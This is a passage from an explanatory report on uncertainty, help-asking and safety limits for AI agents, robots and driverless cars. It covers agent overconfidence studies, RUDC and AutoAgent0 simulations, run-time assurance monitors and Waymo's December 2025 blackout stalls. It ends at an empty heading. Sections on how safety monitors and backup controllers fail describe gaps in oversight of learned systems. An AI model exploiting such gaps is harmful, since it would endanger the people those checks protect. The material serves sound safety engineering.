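The estimates are also far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to three of the strongest models available at the start of 2026. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. The estimates were barely better than guessing at distinguishing correct solutions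 from incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

When Kaddour and colleagues asked for confidence estimates during a task, the estimates usually fell as the task went on, but by nearly the same amount in successes and failures. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for correct and incorrect solutions about equally, so it did not help tell them apart.

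Later tests with other models gave similar results. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. All of them overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the smaller models overestimated it more.

An agent's confidence can be informative once its work is finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on research questions that required long web searches. The AUROC of the agents' stated confidence averaged 0.85 at the last step, but no confidence measure exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 when the agents were 90% of the way through. One reason is that agents often switch from one line of search to another, so early confidence may concern a line they later abandon. Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end and restarting if confidence is low. This suits a web search,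 but restarting a robot's task cannot undo physical damage such as a fire.

Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for confidence that matched the final outcome of simulated household tasks described in text. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but AUROC in the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. The agent mostly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. A robot with this ability could ask for help before starting a difficult job, but it would get little warning that a particular attempt was going wrong.

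### Missing options and unfamiliar instructions

KnowNo's guarantee also requires an accurate description of the scene. If the vision system misses the plastic bowl, the instruction seems to clearly mean the metal one, and the robot may put it in the microwave without asking.

An incomplete list of actions is less serious, because "an option not listed here" can stay in the set and the person can supply the missing action. But the threshold may remove the right option, even when that option is "an option not listed here". If only one wrong option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks and the person stops it. Both outcomes count as failures in the success rate, although a robot that stops is usually much less harmful than one that puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A success target of 85% therefore does not limit how many of the remaining 15% of cases involve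 dangerous actions.

The guarantee also requires new instructions to resemble the calibration set. Ren and colleagues met this condition by drawing their calibration and test scenarios from the same distributions, but a real household would not meet it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) presents a method for translating instructions into formal rules for a robot. Its guarantee failed when instructions differed from the calibration set, although the method still performed reasonably well.

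*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test made up of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one ambiguous and one clear. In 42% of the pairs, the ambiguity concerns a personal preference, such as which mug to use, so the robot should ask. Most of the others require common sense, and a robot shouldn't need to ask, for example, whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. KnowNo and two related methods all performed poorly on the test with four language models that are now old. Ivanova and colleagues concluded that the models' scores are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. Since poor scores lead to more questions, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, and reports substantially fewer requests for help.

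### Asking as a fallback

Like any fallback, asking for help can fail. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person always answers correctly. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials, so if 5% of the answers were wrong, the share of right plans would fall by about 3 percentage points, from 87% to 84%, just below the target. With movements that succeed 86% of the time, the robot would complete about 72% of its tasks.

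The threshold rule for precautions, p > C/H, can include this risk. Here p is the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, H the cost of a wrong action and C the cost of asking. If the person's answer is wrong or too late with probability r, asking costs C + rH on average, so the robot should ask when

p > C/H + r.

If a wrong action is 200 times as bad as an interruption and the person is never wrong, the robot should ask when its chance of acting wrongly exceeds 0.5%. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 5.5%. The threshold stays above the person's error rate however harmful a mistake would be, so asking helps only if the person is more reliable than the robot.

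Frequent questions may also make r larger. According to research that Ivanova and colleagues cite, clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges when one person instructs another. KnowNo asked for help in 67% of its kitchen trials, although many of the instructions it received were deliberately ambiguous. People who are asked that often may start to answer without thinking, much as the operator in Tempe stopped watching the road. A helper who serves many robots may also be too busy to answer.

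KnowNo sets no time limit for an answer. Waiting is harmless while both bowls are on the counter, but not while oil is heating on a stove. In that case the robot needs a second fallback that requires no answer, such as turning off the heat before it asks.

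## Simulated driving with uncertainty monitors and safety limits

In closed-loop simulation, unlike in the driving tests on nuScenes recordings, each action affects what happens next. In autumn 2026, researchers used it to test two ways of making a learned driver safer. RUDC tightens or loosens a safety limit according to the driver's uncertainty, and AutoAgent0 checks each planned path against fixed rules.

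### RUDC: learning from the worst outcomes

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross a four-lane intersection without traffic lights. They used reinforcement learning, in which the car tried actions and received points for the results. It gained 50 points for arriving and lost 50 for a collision, with smaller amounts for progress, smooth driving and distance from other vehicles.

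An ordinary learner estimates the average total reward each action will bring. RUDC estimates the distribution of possible totals and chooses actions by their conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. For example, entering the intersection now might bring 60 points in 98 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other two, while waiting always brings 50. Entering has the higher average, but it carries a small risk of a loss that waiting avoids.

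| Average taken over | Enter now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 57.8 | 50 | Enter |
| Worst 25% | 51.2 | 50 | Enter |
| Worst 5% | 16 | 50 | Wait |

RUDC uses the worst 25%, which in this example still allows a 2% chance of a collision. Li and colleagues found that smaller fractions generally reduced violations, but that a very small one made the car treat normal traffic as hazardous and freeze.

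Five networks, called critics, each estimate the distribution. The spread of their CVaR estimates measures epistemic uncertainty. The variance within the worst 25% of each critic's distribution, averaged across the critics, measures aleatoric uncertainty. If the CVaR estimates are 48, 50, 51, 52 and 54 points, their standard deviation is 2. If they are 11, 41, 51, 61 and 91, the average is the same but the standard deviation is 26. With an aleatoric standard deviation of 10, the total uncertainty is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2 in the first case and √(26² + 10²) = 28 in the second.

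### A safety limit that changes with uncertainty

A control barrier function, h, is positive while the car is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. For another vehicle at distance d, with a required separation of m, RUDC uses

h = d² − m².

The barrier condition allows h to shrink by at most a fraction λ in each step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now).

If h starts positive and every step meets this condition, h can never become negative. If m is 6 metres, λ is 0.1 and a step lasts a tenth of a second, the car may close the gap at up to 9.3 metres per second when the gap is 20 metres, but at only 3.3 metres per second when it is 10 metres. When the learned driver proposes an action that breaks the condition, the software finds the closest action that satisfies it.

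RUDC adds a term δ that depends on the total uncertainty:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now) − δ.

δ is positive below the 95th percentile of uncertainty, which loosens the limit, and negative above it, which tightens the limit. The tightening is twice as steep beyond the 97.5th percentile. In the example at 10 metres, a δ of 1 raises the permitted closing speed to 3.8 metres per second and a δ of −1.6 lowers it to 2.4. A separate network corrects errors in the predicted value of h.

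If conditions match those used to set the percentiles, the limit is looser than the standard one about 95% of the time, which weakens the proof of safety. If δ stayed at 1, h could fall as low as −10, which would let the other vehicle come within 5.1 metres instead of 6. The adjustable barrier is therefore better understood as a control setting that works well in tests than as a guarantee of safety.

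### Results at the intersection

Li and colleagues tested the car on trips to random exits in traffic of 20 vehicles per kilometre, and on left turns across traffic of 30 vehicles per kilometre. A run counted as frozen if the car ran out of time and as a violation if it ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules. The table includes three existing learning methods and three versions of RUDC with parts removed.

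| Method | Random exit: completed / frozen / violation | Dense left turn: completed / frozen / violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner (SAC) | 75.4% / 3.5% / 21.1% | 61.3% / 3.3% / 35.3% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 88.5% / 0.0% / 11.5% | 81.6% / 1.9% / 16.5% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% / 42.0% / 15.0% | 36.9% / 47.3% / 15.8% |
| RUDC | 92.3% / 3.2% / 4.5% | 86.3% / 5.8% / 7.9% |
| Ensemble learner, no barrier | 78.9% / 5.9% / 15.2% | 73.2% / 4.5% / 28.5% |
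| RUDC without the barrier | 89.4% / 0.1% / 10.1% | 83.3% / 1.2% / 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier only | 9.2% / 86.2% / 4.6% | 8.5% / 88.1% / 3.4% |

The Unrolling Safety Layer, which repeatedly adjusts an action to lower its predicted safety cost, was the best of the seven existing methods. Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery driver when predicted risk passes a threshold, froze in almost half of the runs. The RUDC figures are for one of two barrier formulas; the other gave similar results.

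Learning the distribution of outcomes appears to account for much of the improvement. In dense traffic, RUDC without its barrier had just over half as many violations as the ensemble learner. Adding the adjustable barrier roughly halved violations, from 15.5% to 7.9%, but increased frozen runs from 1.2% to 5.8%. On the random trips, RUDC averaged 7.3 metres per second, compared with 8.7 for the Unrolling Safety Layer.

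The fixed barrier's failure is weaker evidence for adjusting the limit than it seems. Li and colleagues chose the barrier's settings for the fewest violations, which favours settings that make the car barely move. They didn't test a looser fixed barrier, so part of RUDC's advantage may come from being less strict on average. The fixed barrier also did not eliminate violations. It relies on the assumption that other vehicles keep a constant velocity, and sometimes no action within the limits of the brakes and steering can satisfy it.

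In one chosen run, three crashed vehicles blocked the intersection. Uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached, and the barrier made it brake and creep around the wreckage. Uncertainty then fell, and the limit relaxed. A second bottleneck caused another rise, and the car steered away, slowed down and reached its exit. The mechanism worked as intended in this unfamiliar scene, but Li and colleagues give no success rate for blocked intersections.

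### AutoAgent0: checking paths against rules

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system of the same name that supervises an existing driving network without retraining it. It works in four steps:

1. A separate detector locates road users and obstacles.
2. A rule-based verifier scores the paths that the driving network proposes.
3. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses from 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle. Ordinary software calculates the path, and the verifier checks it.
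4. If no manoeuvre passes, the car brakes.

The verifier's score is

G × (5T + 5P + 2L)/12.

T is 1 if the path keeps enough time between the car and others, P measures progress from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends close enough to the centre of a lane. G is normally 1, but it falls to 0 if the software predicts an imminent collision or too little time to avoid a pedestrian, and also falls if the path ends off the driving lanes. A path passes if it scores at least 0.43. A path that comes too close to another car but is otherwise perfect scores 7/12, or 0.58, so it still passes.

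The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 routes in the CARLA simulator. Half of the routes contain unfamiliar versions of situations in the other half. The researchers compared AutoAgent0 with other supervision methods by running each method once on 160 routes, with the same driving network (SparseDriveV2) and the same detector.

The responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) rules request braking when the car is closer to others than a calculated safe distance. That distance assumes that the car ahead brakes hard and that the following car accelerates through its response time before braking gently. With the settings used here and both cars at 10 metres per second, the distance is

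10 + 1 + 12²/(2 × 4) − 10²/(2 × 8) ≈ 23 metres.

Two versions of model predictive control (MPC) planned around the predicted positions of other road users. An uncertainty monitor sent a braking request when the driving network gave many candidate paths similar scores.

| Method | Routes completed successfully | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.8% | 66.7 |
| With RSS | 55.6% | 69.5 |
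| With MPC, speed only | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| With MPC, speed and steering | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| With uncertainty monitor | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| With AutoAgent0 | 83.8% | 80.7 |

A route is unsuccessful if the car collides or times out, whereas the driving score gives partial credit for distance covered and deducts for infractions. RSS, speed-only MPC and the uncertainty monitor slightly raised the score but lowered the success rate. That pattern would fit fewer collisions and more stalled cars, although the comparison has no separate collision figures. The uncertainty monitor did especially badly on the unfamiliar routes, where it lowered the success rate from 52.5% to 32.5%.

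### A warning that did not last

In one encounter that *AutoAgent0* examines in detail, a pedestrian was in the car's lane. The car hit the pedestrian when the driving network ran alone, and also when the uncertainty monitor was added. The monitor was designed to slow the car at 2.5 metres per second squared in such cases, and then stop it if the warning continued. But it acted only after its score had stayed above about 0.923 for three updates in a row. The warning in this encounter did not last that long, so the monitor never requested braking.

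The driving network runs 20 times per simulated second. If the monitor updated at the same rate, three updates took only 0.15 seconds. But the count restarted whenever the score dropped, so a score that was high for two updates, low for one and high for two more would never trigger the monitor, even though it was high most of the time. Like Uber's one-second suppression of braking, the rule filters out brief false alarms but can also filter out real ones.

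The score was a poor measure of danger. It combined the entropy of the top 32 candidate paths' scores with the gap between the best two, and the researchers call it a heuristic, not a calibrated probability of failure. The score can be low even when the path the network confidently prefers leads into a pedestrian. AutoAgent0 avoided the collision because its verifier rejected the path, regardless of the network's confidence. The car held its brakes and later drove on. RSS and MPC also avoided this collision.

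In another chosen encounter, animals crossed the road, and AutoAgent0 was the only method that avoided a collision. The uncertainty monitor did not trigger. RSS requested braking, but the software kept the original path because that path had a higher score.

The comparison applied this scoring rule to all the alternative methods. If the detector missed an obstacle, a full-speed path could earn a perfect score, which no braking path could exceed. The uncertainty monitor therefore could not compensate for some of the perception errors that such monitors are supposed to catch. The results are good evidence against this monitor but weaker evidence about uncertainty monitors with calibrated estimates and direct control of the brakes.

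### Recovering from a stop

Tests on all 200 routes show how each part of AutoAgent0 contributed.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With verifier, braking if no path passes | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| With improved detection as well | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well (full system) | 83.4% | 14.5 |
| Full system with perfect knowledge of the scene | 90.3% | 11.0 |

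The verifier prevented most collisions but left many cars stuck. Recovery manoeuvres freed some of them, adding about nine successes and about nine collisions per 100 routes. On these figures, the manoeuvres are worthwhile only if failing to finish a route is about as bad as a collision, which is rarely true on a real street. The version that brakes when no path passes the verifier's check was the safest.

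Choosing a suitable manoeuvre also mattered. When the software picked one at random, only 73.0% of routes succeeded, slightly fewer than with braking alone, and there were 21 collisions per 100 routes.

### What carries over from simulation

Simulation made these comparisons possible by letting researchers repeat one encounter with each method or remove a safety component to see what happens, which would be unacceptable with real pedestrians. AutoAgent0 led the unsupervised network by 32 routes in the 160-route comparison, too many to attribute to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. In a test of the verifier's threshold on 34 routes, settings of 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 led to about four, two and five collisions, an order that is probably due to chance.

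The absolute rates don't transfer to real roads. Fail2Drive consists of deliberately difficult situations, and RUDC's violation rate of 4.5% depends on its simulated traffic, in which the other vehicles followed a standard driving model and yielded according to priority when a collision was predicted. RUDC also received the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so its tests included none of the detection errors described in earlier sections. AutoAgent0 used simulated sensors, but the researchers had trained parts of its detector on sensor data from the same simulator.

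The simulation also paused whenever AutoAgent0's language model was choosing a recovery manoeuvre, giving it time that a real car would not have. Requests to the model took a median of 4.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h would travel 35 metres. The researchers acknowledge that their safety results do not show protection during such a delay. RUDC took 22 milliseconds per decision on average and always less than 60, which is fast enough for its ten decisions a second.

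### The case for enforced limits

Both systems rely on limits that can overrule a learned driver. *The Evolving Paradigm of Reliability Engineering for Complex Systems* calls this approach "uncertainty control". It argues that engineers often cannot identify everything that affects a complex system or model how those factors interact, so a calculated failure probability may mean little.

The review therefore proposes a safety envelope, a set of states that the machine must not leave whatever its learned software does. Engineers would then need to verify only the small mechanism that enforces the envelope, not a network with millions of parameters. The review still recommends using statistics and forecasts of wear, but as inputs to this mechanism.

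*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that uncertainty estimates can flag perception outputs that may be unreliable, but they do not guarantee that the vehicle will stay safe.

### Run-time assurance

The usual way to enforce such an envelope is run-time assurance, which grew out of the Simplex architecture that Lui Sha pioneered. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely and update control software while a system was running. It has four parts:

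- a complex controller, such as a neural network, which normally operates the machine;
- a simpler backup controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly;
- a monitor, which predicts whether the machine is about to leave the safety envelope;
- a switch, which hands control to the backup when the monitor requires it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a learned controller that stays in control only while the conditions that make it safe hold. At each step, a monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the machine safe if the learned controller acted for one more step. For example, a car driving at 15 metres per second towards an obstacle needs 18.75 metres to stop if its backup controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels another 1.5 metres between checks,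 so the backup must take over while at least 20.25 metres remain.

The review describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory study in which a neural network controlled an F-16 and sometimes produced sudden oscillations. A simple backup controller intercepted all of them and kept the aircraft within its structural limits, without interfering with normal flight.

A safe stop can still leave the task unfinished. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime assurance systems for driving check for collisions and road boundaries, but not whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. AutoAgent0's verifier had this problem before the researchers added recovery manoeuvres.

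### Limits also depend on perception

The main objection to replacing uncertainty estimates with limits is that the monitor still needs accurate measurements of the machine's position and surroundings. If the car's distance reading may be 2 metres too long, the switch in the example must act at 22.25 metres instead of 20.25. To choose that margin, engineers have to bound the error, which is itself a form of uncertainty quantification. No margin helps if the sensors miss the obstacle altogether.

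The review warns that run-time assurance fails if the backup relies on the same flawed perception as the learned controller, or if the switch to the backup happens too late to prevent an accident. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the backup fails to correct it 0.2% of the time. If the two failures are independent, an accident occurs about once in 500,000 hours. If one missed obstacle causes both, the rate could approach once in 1,000 hours.

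The argument for safety limits is therefore strongest when instruments directly measure the quantity being limited, such as the load on an F-16's wings, and weaker on a street, where the monitor may not detect a pedestrian.

Bansal and colleagues address this by giving the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which processes lidar data with geometry instead of a neural network. An earlier proof shows that it will detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect every obstacle 1 metre tall within 40 metres, but obstacles half a metre tall only within 15 metres. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared could stop within those distances from 79 and 48 km/h. The speed limit needed for the guarantee therefore depends on the smallest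 obstacle the car must avoid.

The original version of this system always stopped the car completely when the learned detector missed an obstacle, even one in another lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce needless stops by letting the safety layer use the learned software's lane markings. They prove that the car is still protected against missed obstacles as long as the lane markings are correct. They also prove that the safety layer must not use anything that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both detectors.

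Lane and obstacle detection still use the same sensors, so glare might affect both, and the guarantee does not cover that case. The guarantee also assumes that no sensor fails, and it holds only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away. It therefore would not have covered Elaine Herzberg, who was walking across the car's path.

### Monitors that overestimate risk

Another response is to make the monitor cautious. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines a cautious monitor as one whose risk estimate is never lower than the best estimate possible from the same sensor readings. A monitor that always reported a 100% risk would meet this definition, so the aim is also to keep the estimate as close as possible to the best one.

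The monitor uses a hidden Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states that the sensors reveal only imperfectly. This model gives each change of state a range of probabilities, rather than the single probability used in an ordinary model. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any combination of values within the ranges would produce.

Suppose an aircraft is about to land while a vehicle waits beside the runway. In 20 earlier cases, the vehicle drove onto the runway three times, or 15%. With so little data, the true probability might be anywhere from 5% to 40%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, an ordinary monitor, which uses the 15% estimate, stays silent, while the cautious one, which uses the top of the range, sounds an alarm. After 2,000 cases with the same proportion, the range might narrow to 13% to 17%, and neither would sound an alarm. The extra caution decreases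 as more data becomes available.

In a simulation in which one robot tracked another, the ordinary model underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, usually by a small amount. The cautious monitor almost always overestimated it. The difference was larger in an artificial test with very rare states, where the ordinary model had too few examples and rated some high-risk situations as low-risk. In the smaller runway simulation, the cautious monitor gave only slightly more false alarms than the best possible monitor.

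The method guarantees caution only if the true probabilities lie within the learned ranges and the model includes every relevant state. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in a test based on snakes and ladders, the monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. Larger models were also hard to learn. Of the tests on the two most detailed runway simulations, one did not finish within 12 hours, and in the other every method's estimates were far from the best possible.

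## Waymo's robotaxis in a blackout and in floods

AutoAgent0's simulated car braked whenever no path passed its checks, which kept it out of most collisions but left it stuck on many routes. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had the same problem on real streets on 20 December 2025. A power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stood at intersections waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go. Four months later, a Waymo car in Texas made the opposite mistake when it detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but drove on.

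### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive reported that the outage affected about 130,000 customers of PG&E, the local utility. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

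Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state bodies that oversee robotaxis. The table combines Waymo's account with the times reported by the utility.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic lights go dark; Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 1:09 pm | Start of the main outage, according to PG&E |
| About 3 pm | Outage peaks; Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
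| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends service and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. After the other stops, people had to retrieve the car manually. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63 retrievals, which matches the remaining 4%.

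SFCTA appears to have confused stops with cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, since each car in the area made about two such stops on average. Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary congestion, so the figure overstates the delays at dark signals. However, the figure also excludes stops shorter than two minutes, and a car that waits 90 seconds at a four-way stop still holds up the traffic behind it.

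The most serious consequences involved emergency crews. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in their way, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city buses were stuck too. Waymo told the commission it knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive to have the cars taken off the road. Lurie said the company complied but needed to be more proactive.

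### Seventy helpers for 3,000 cars

The kitchen robot that asked which bowl to use had one person to answer it, whereas robotaxis share a pool of remote staff. In remote assistance, a person advises the car but does not drive it, and the car's software decides whether to follow the advice. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written in reply to Senator Edward Markey, compares remote assistance at Aurora, a driverless truck company, to a dispatcher advising human truckers. In its own letter to Markey, Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow each flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents do not watch any particular car, and they usually handle a request in seconds and then return to the pool.

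Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The fleet has since grown by about half, to 4,488 vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo expects the number of requests per mile to keep falling.

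A small pool of helpers is enough when cars need help at different times. Suppose 800 cars each need help 1% of the time. On average, eight need it at once. If their needs are independent, more than 20 need it at once only about 0.01% of the time, so 20 helpers are almost always enough. But if a blackout makes every car need help 10% of the time, about 80 need it at once, and the 20 helpers fall behind immediately.

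Reliability engineers would call the blackout a common-cause failure of a fallback, because one event made many cars need help at once and used up the help available. The blackout also weakened other safeguards. Waymo's facilities lost power, and the company told a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. Congestion probably also slowed the crews sent to retrieve cars.

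### How the queue grows

A calculation with invented rates shows how quickly such a pool can fall behind. If 70 helpers each take 30 seconds per request, they can clear 140 requests a minute, which is more than enough when 100 come in. If a blackout raises incoming requests to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 every minute.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car to ask |
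|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 | 1,200 | 8.6 minutes |
| 30 | 1,800 | 12.9 minutes |

The queue also outlasts the surge. If the rate drops back to 100 a minute after 20 minutes, the helpers reduce the queue by 40 a minute and need another half hour to clear it. If the company notices after five minutes and brings the rate down to 100, clearing the queue takes seven and a half minutes. Cutting requests by 30% from the start, from 200 to 140 a minute, would prevent a lasting queue.

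These numbers are larger than San Francisco's, where only 829 Waymo cars were in the area at any point that afternoon and evening. A real queue would also grow more slowly as more cars joined it, because a waiting car does not approach another dark signal.

Waymo's published figures suggest that its effective capacity was far below 140 requests a minute. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed one confirmation, and all had taken place in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension of service, there would have been only 127 requests a minute. In reality, the crossings were spread over the day and only some needed confirmation.

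Several things could explain the difference. Agents can answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them to handle, and the pool also serves other cities. Traffic jams may have produced other kinds of request, and each answer may have taken longer than 30 seconds. The number of agents on duty that evening is also unclear, since the figure of 70 dates from two months later.

Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the outage might have cut the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed its queue badly. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the last explanation best. Smith had seen this problem elsewhere in the industry, and warned that sorting and assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone.

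Smith also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, which makes the order in which helpers answer them important. If three cars stand in line and a helper answers the third one first, no car moves, and the answer may be out of date by the time the other two have gone. To avoid this, the company has to manage the cars as one system instead of handling each car's request separately.

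### When asking becomes the greater risk

A queue for help should also change how each car behaves, because it raises C, the cost of asking, in the rule p > C/H + r. Suppose a ten-second wait costs 1 unit, a wrong move into an intersection costs 1,000, and the helper is always right, so r is zero. The car should ask when the chance that its own decision is wrong exceeds 0.1%. If the wait grows to 8.6 minutes and the cost rises in proportion, C is about 52 and the threshold is about 5%. The true cost probably rises faster, because a car stopped in an intersection for eight minutes also blocks the traffic behind it, perhaps including an ambulance.

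If a car's rule for requesting help leaves out the length of the queue, the car will therefore send too many requests when help is scarcest. The rule could include the current waiting time, but Waymo's public accounts do not mention one that does.

Remote assistants can also be wrong, so quick answers are not enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo had assured Markey that its cars can reject advice, but this one followed it. An assistant with hundreds of cars waiting would probably make such mistakes more often.

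### Where a car can safely wait

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The usual example is a vehicle stopped off the road. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, should set a minimum level of safety for this state.

Under the standard, a level 4 system handles its own fallback, while a level 3 system relies on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help belongs at level 4. If it just pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, level 3 arguably fits better. By that test, the cars that waited in San Francisco's intersections did not meet level 4, at least while they were waiting.

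Other companies told Markey about fallbacks that don't need a response from remote staff. According to Interiano, Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote that its cars can pull over without a connection to its staff. It also tracks how busy its helpers are, and will activate more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of cars available to riders. The last measure reduces demand for help before a queue of requests can build up across the fleet.

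Waymo's letter describes a similar fallback for a lost connection, in which the car finds a safe place to pull over. In the blackout, however, the cars seem to have stayed connected but received answers late. The letter mentions no time limit after which a car waiting for an answer pulls over.

Such a limit would have helped only where there was room to pull over. A truck on a freeway usually has a shoulder, but a car at a crowded intersection may not be able to reach the kerb. It may do better to cross slowly when other drivers give way, as people do at a dark signal. The companies' letters describe intended designs and do not show how they would perform in a blackout.

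Once a car is stuck, the company has to move it. Tesla's remote operators may, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo does not allow remote driving. It has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February it had never used the tool outside training. On a city street, someone therefore had to go to the car. Remote driving would avoid the trip, but it is more sensitive to transmission delays and gives attackers another way to take control of a car.

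### Criticism and Waymo's response

Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. Cars that stop and request help in uncertain situations are generally working as their programmers intended, so the company has to plan for many requests at once. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he warned that thousands of stopped robotaxis would cause trouble.

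The timeline supports Koopman's criticism. Waymo suspended service nearly six hours after the first signals went dark and almost three hours after the outage peaked. It could have had fewer cars in the area before the surge began. But its cars were coping well until about 5 pm, and pulling them out at the first dark signal would have stranded riders for no clear benefit. By 5:55 pm the queue had already been growing for almost an hour.

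Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Experts who spoke to Smart Cities Dive considered the failure foreseeable. Smith noted that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended scenario planning for emergencies. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had called for plans that cover overwhelmed remote assistants and robotaxis blocking the road.

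Waymo has since made two changes to address the queue. Staff now get an automatic alert when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act earlier. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the requests they send. At the city hearing in March 2026, the company described further training for its hotline staff and a system for sorting urgent problems from minor ones.

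In the worked example, these changes correspond to acting after five minutes instead of 20 and cutting the rate of requests. Both are sensible, but it is uncertain how they would perform in another outage of that size. Cutting requests also leaves more decisions to the car, which is an improvement only if, as Waymo believes, the car usually judged dark intersections correctly and the confirmations added little. A fix aimed at traffic lights would not prevent a queue after an earthquake or a mobile network failure.

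### What Waymo has not disclosed

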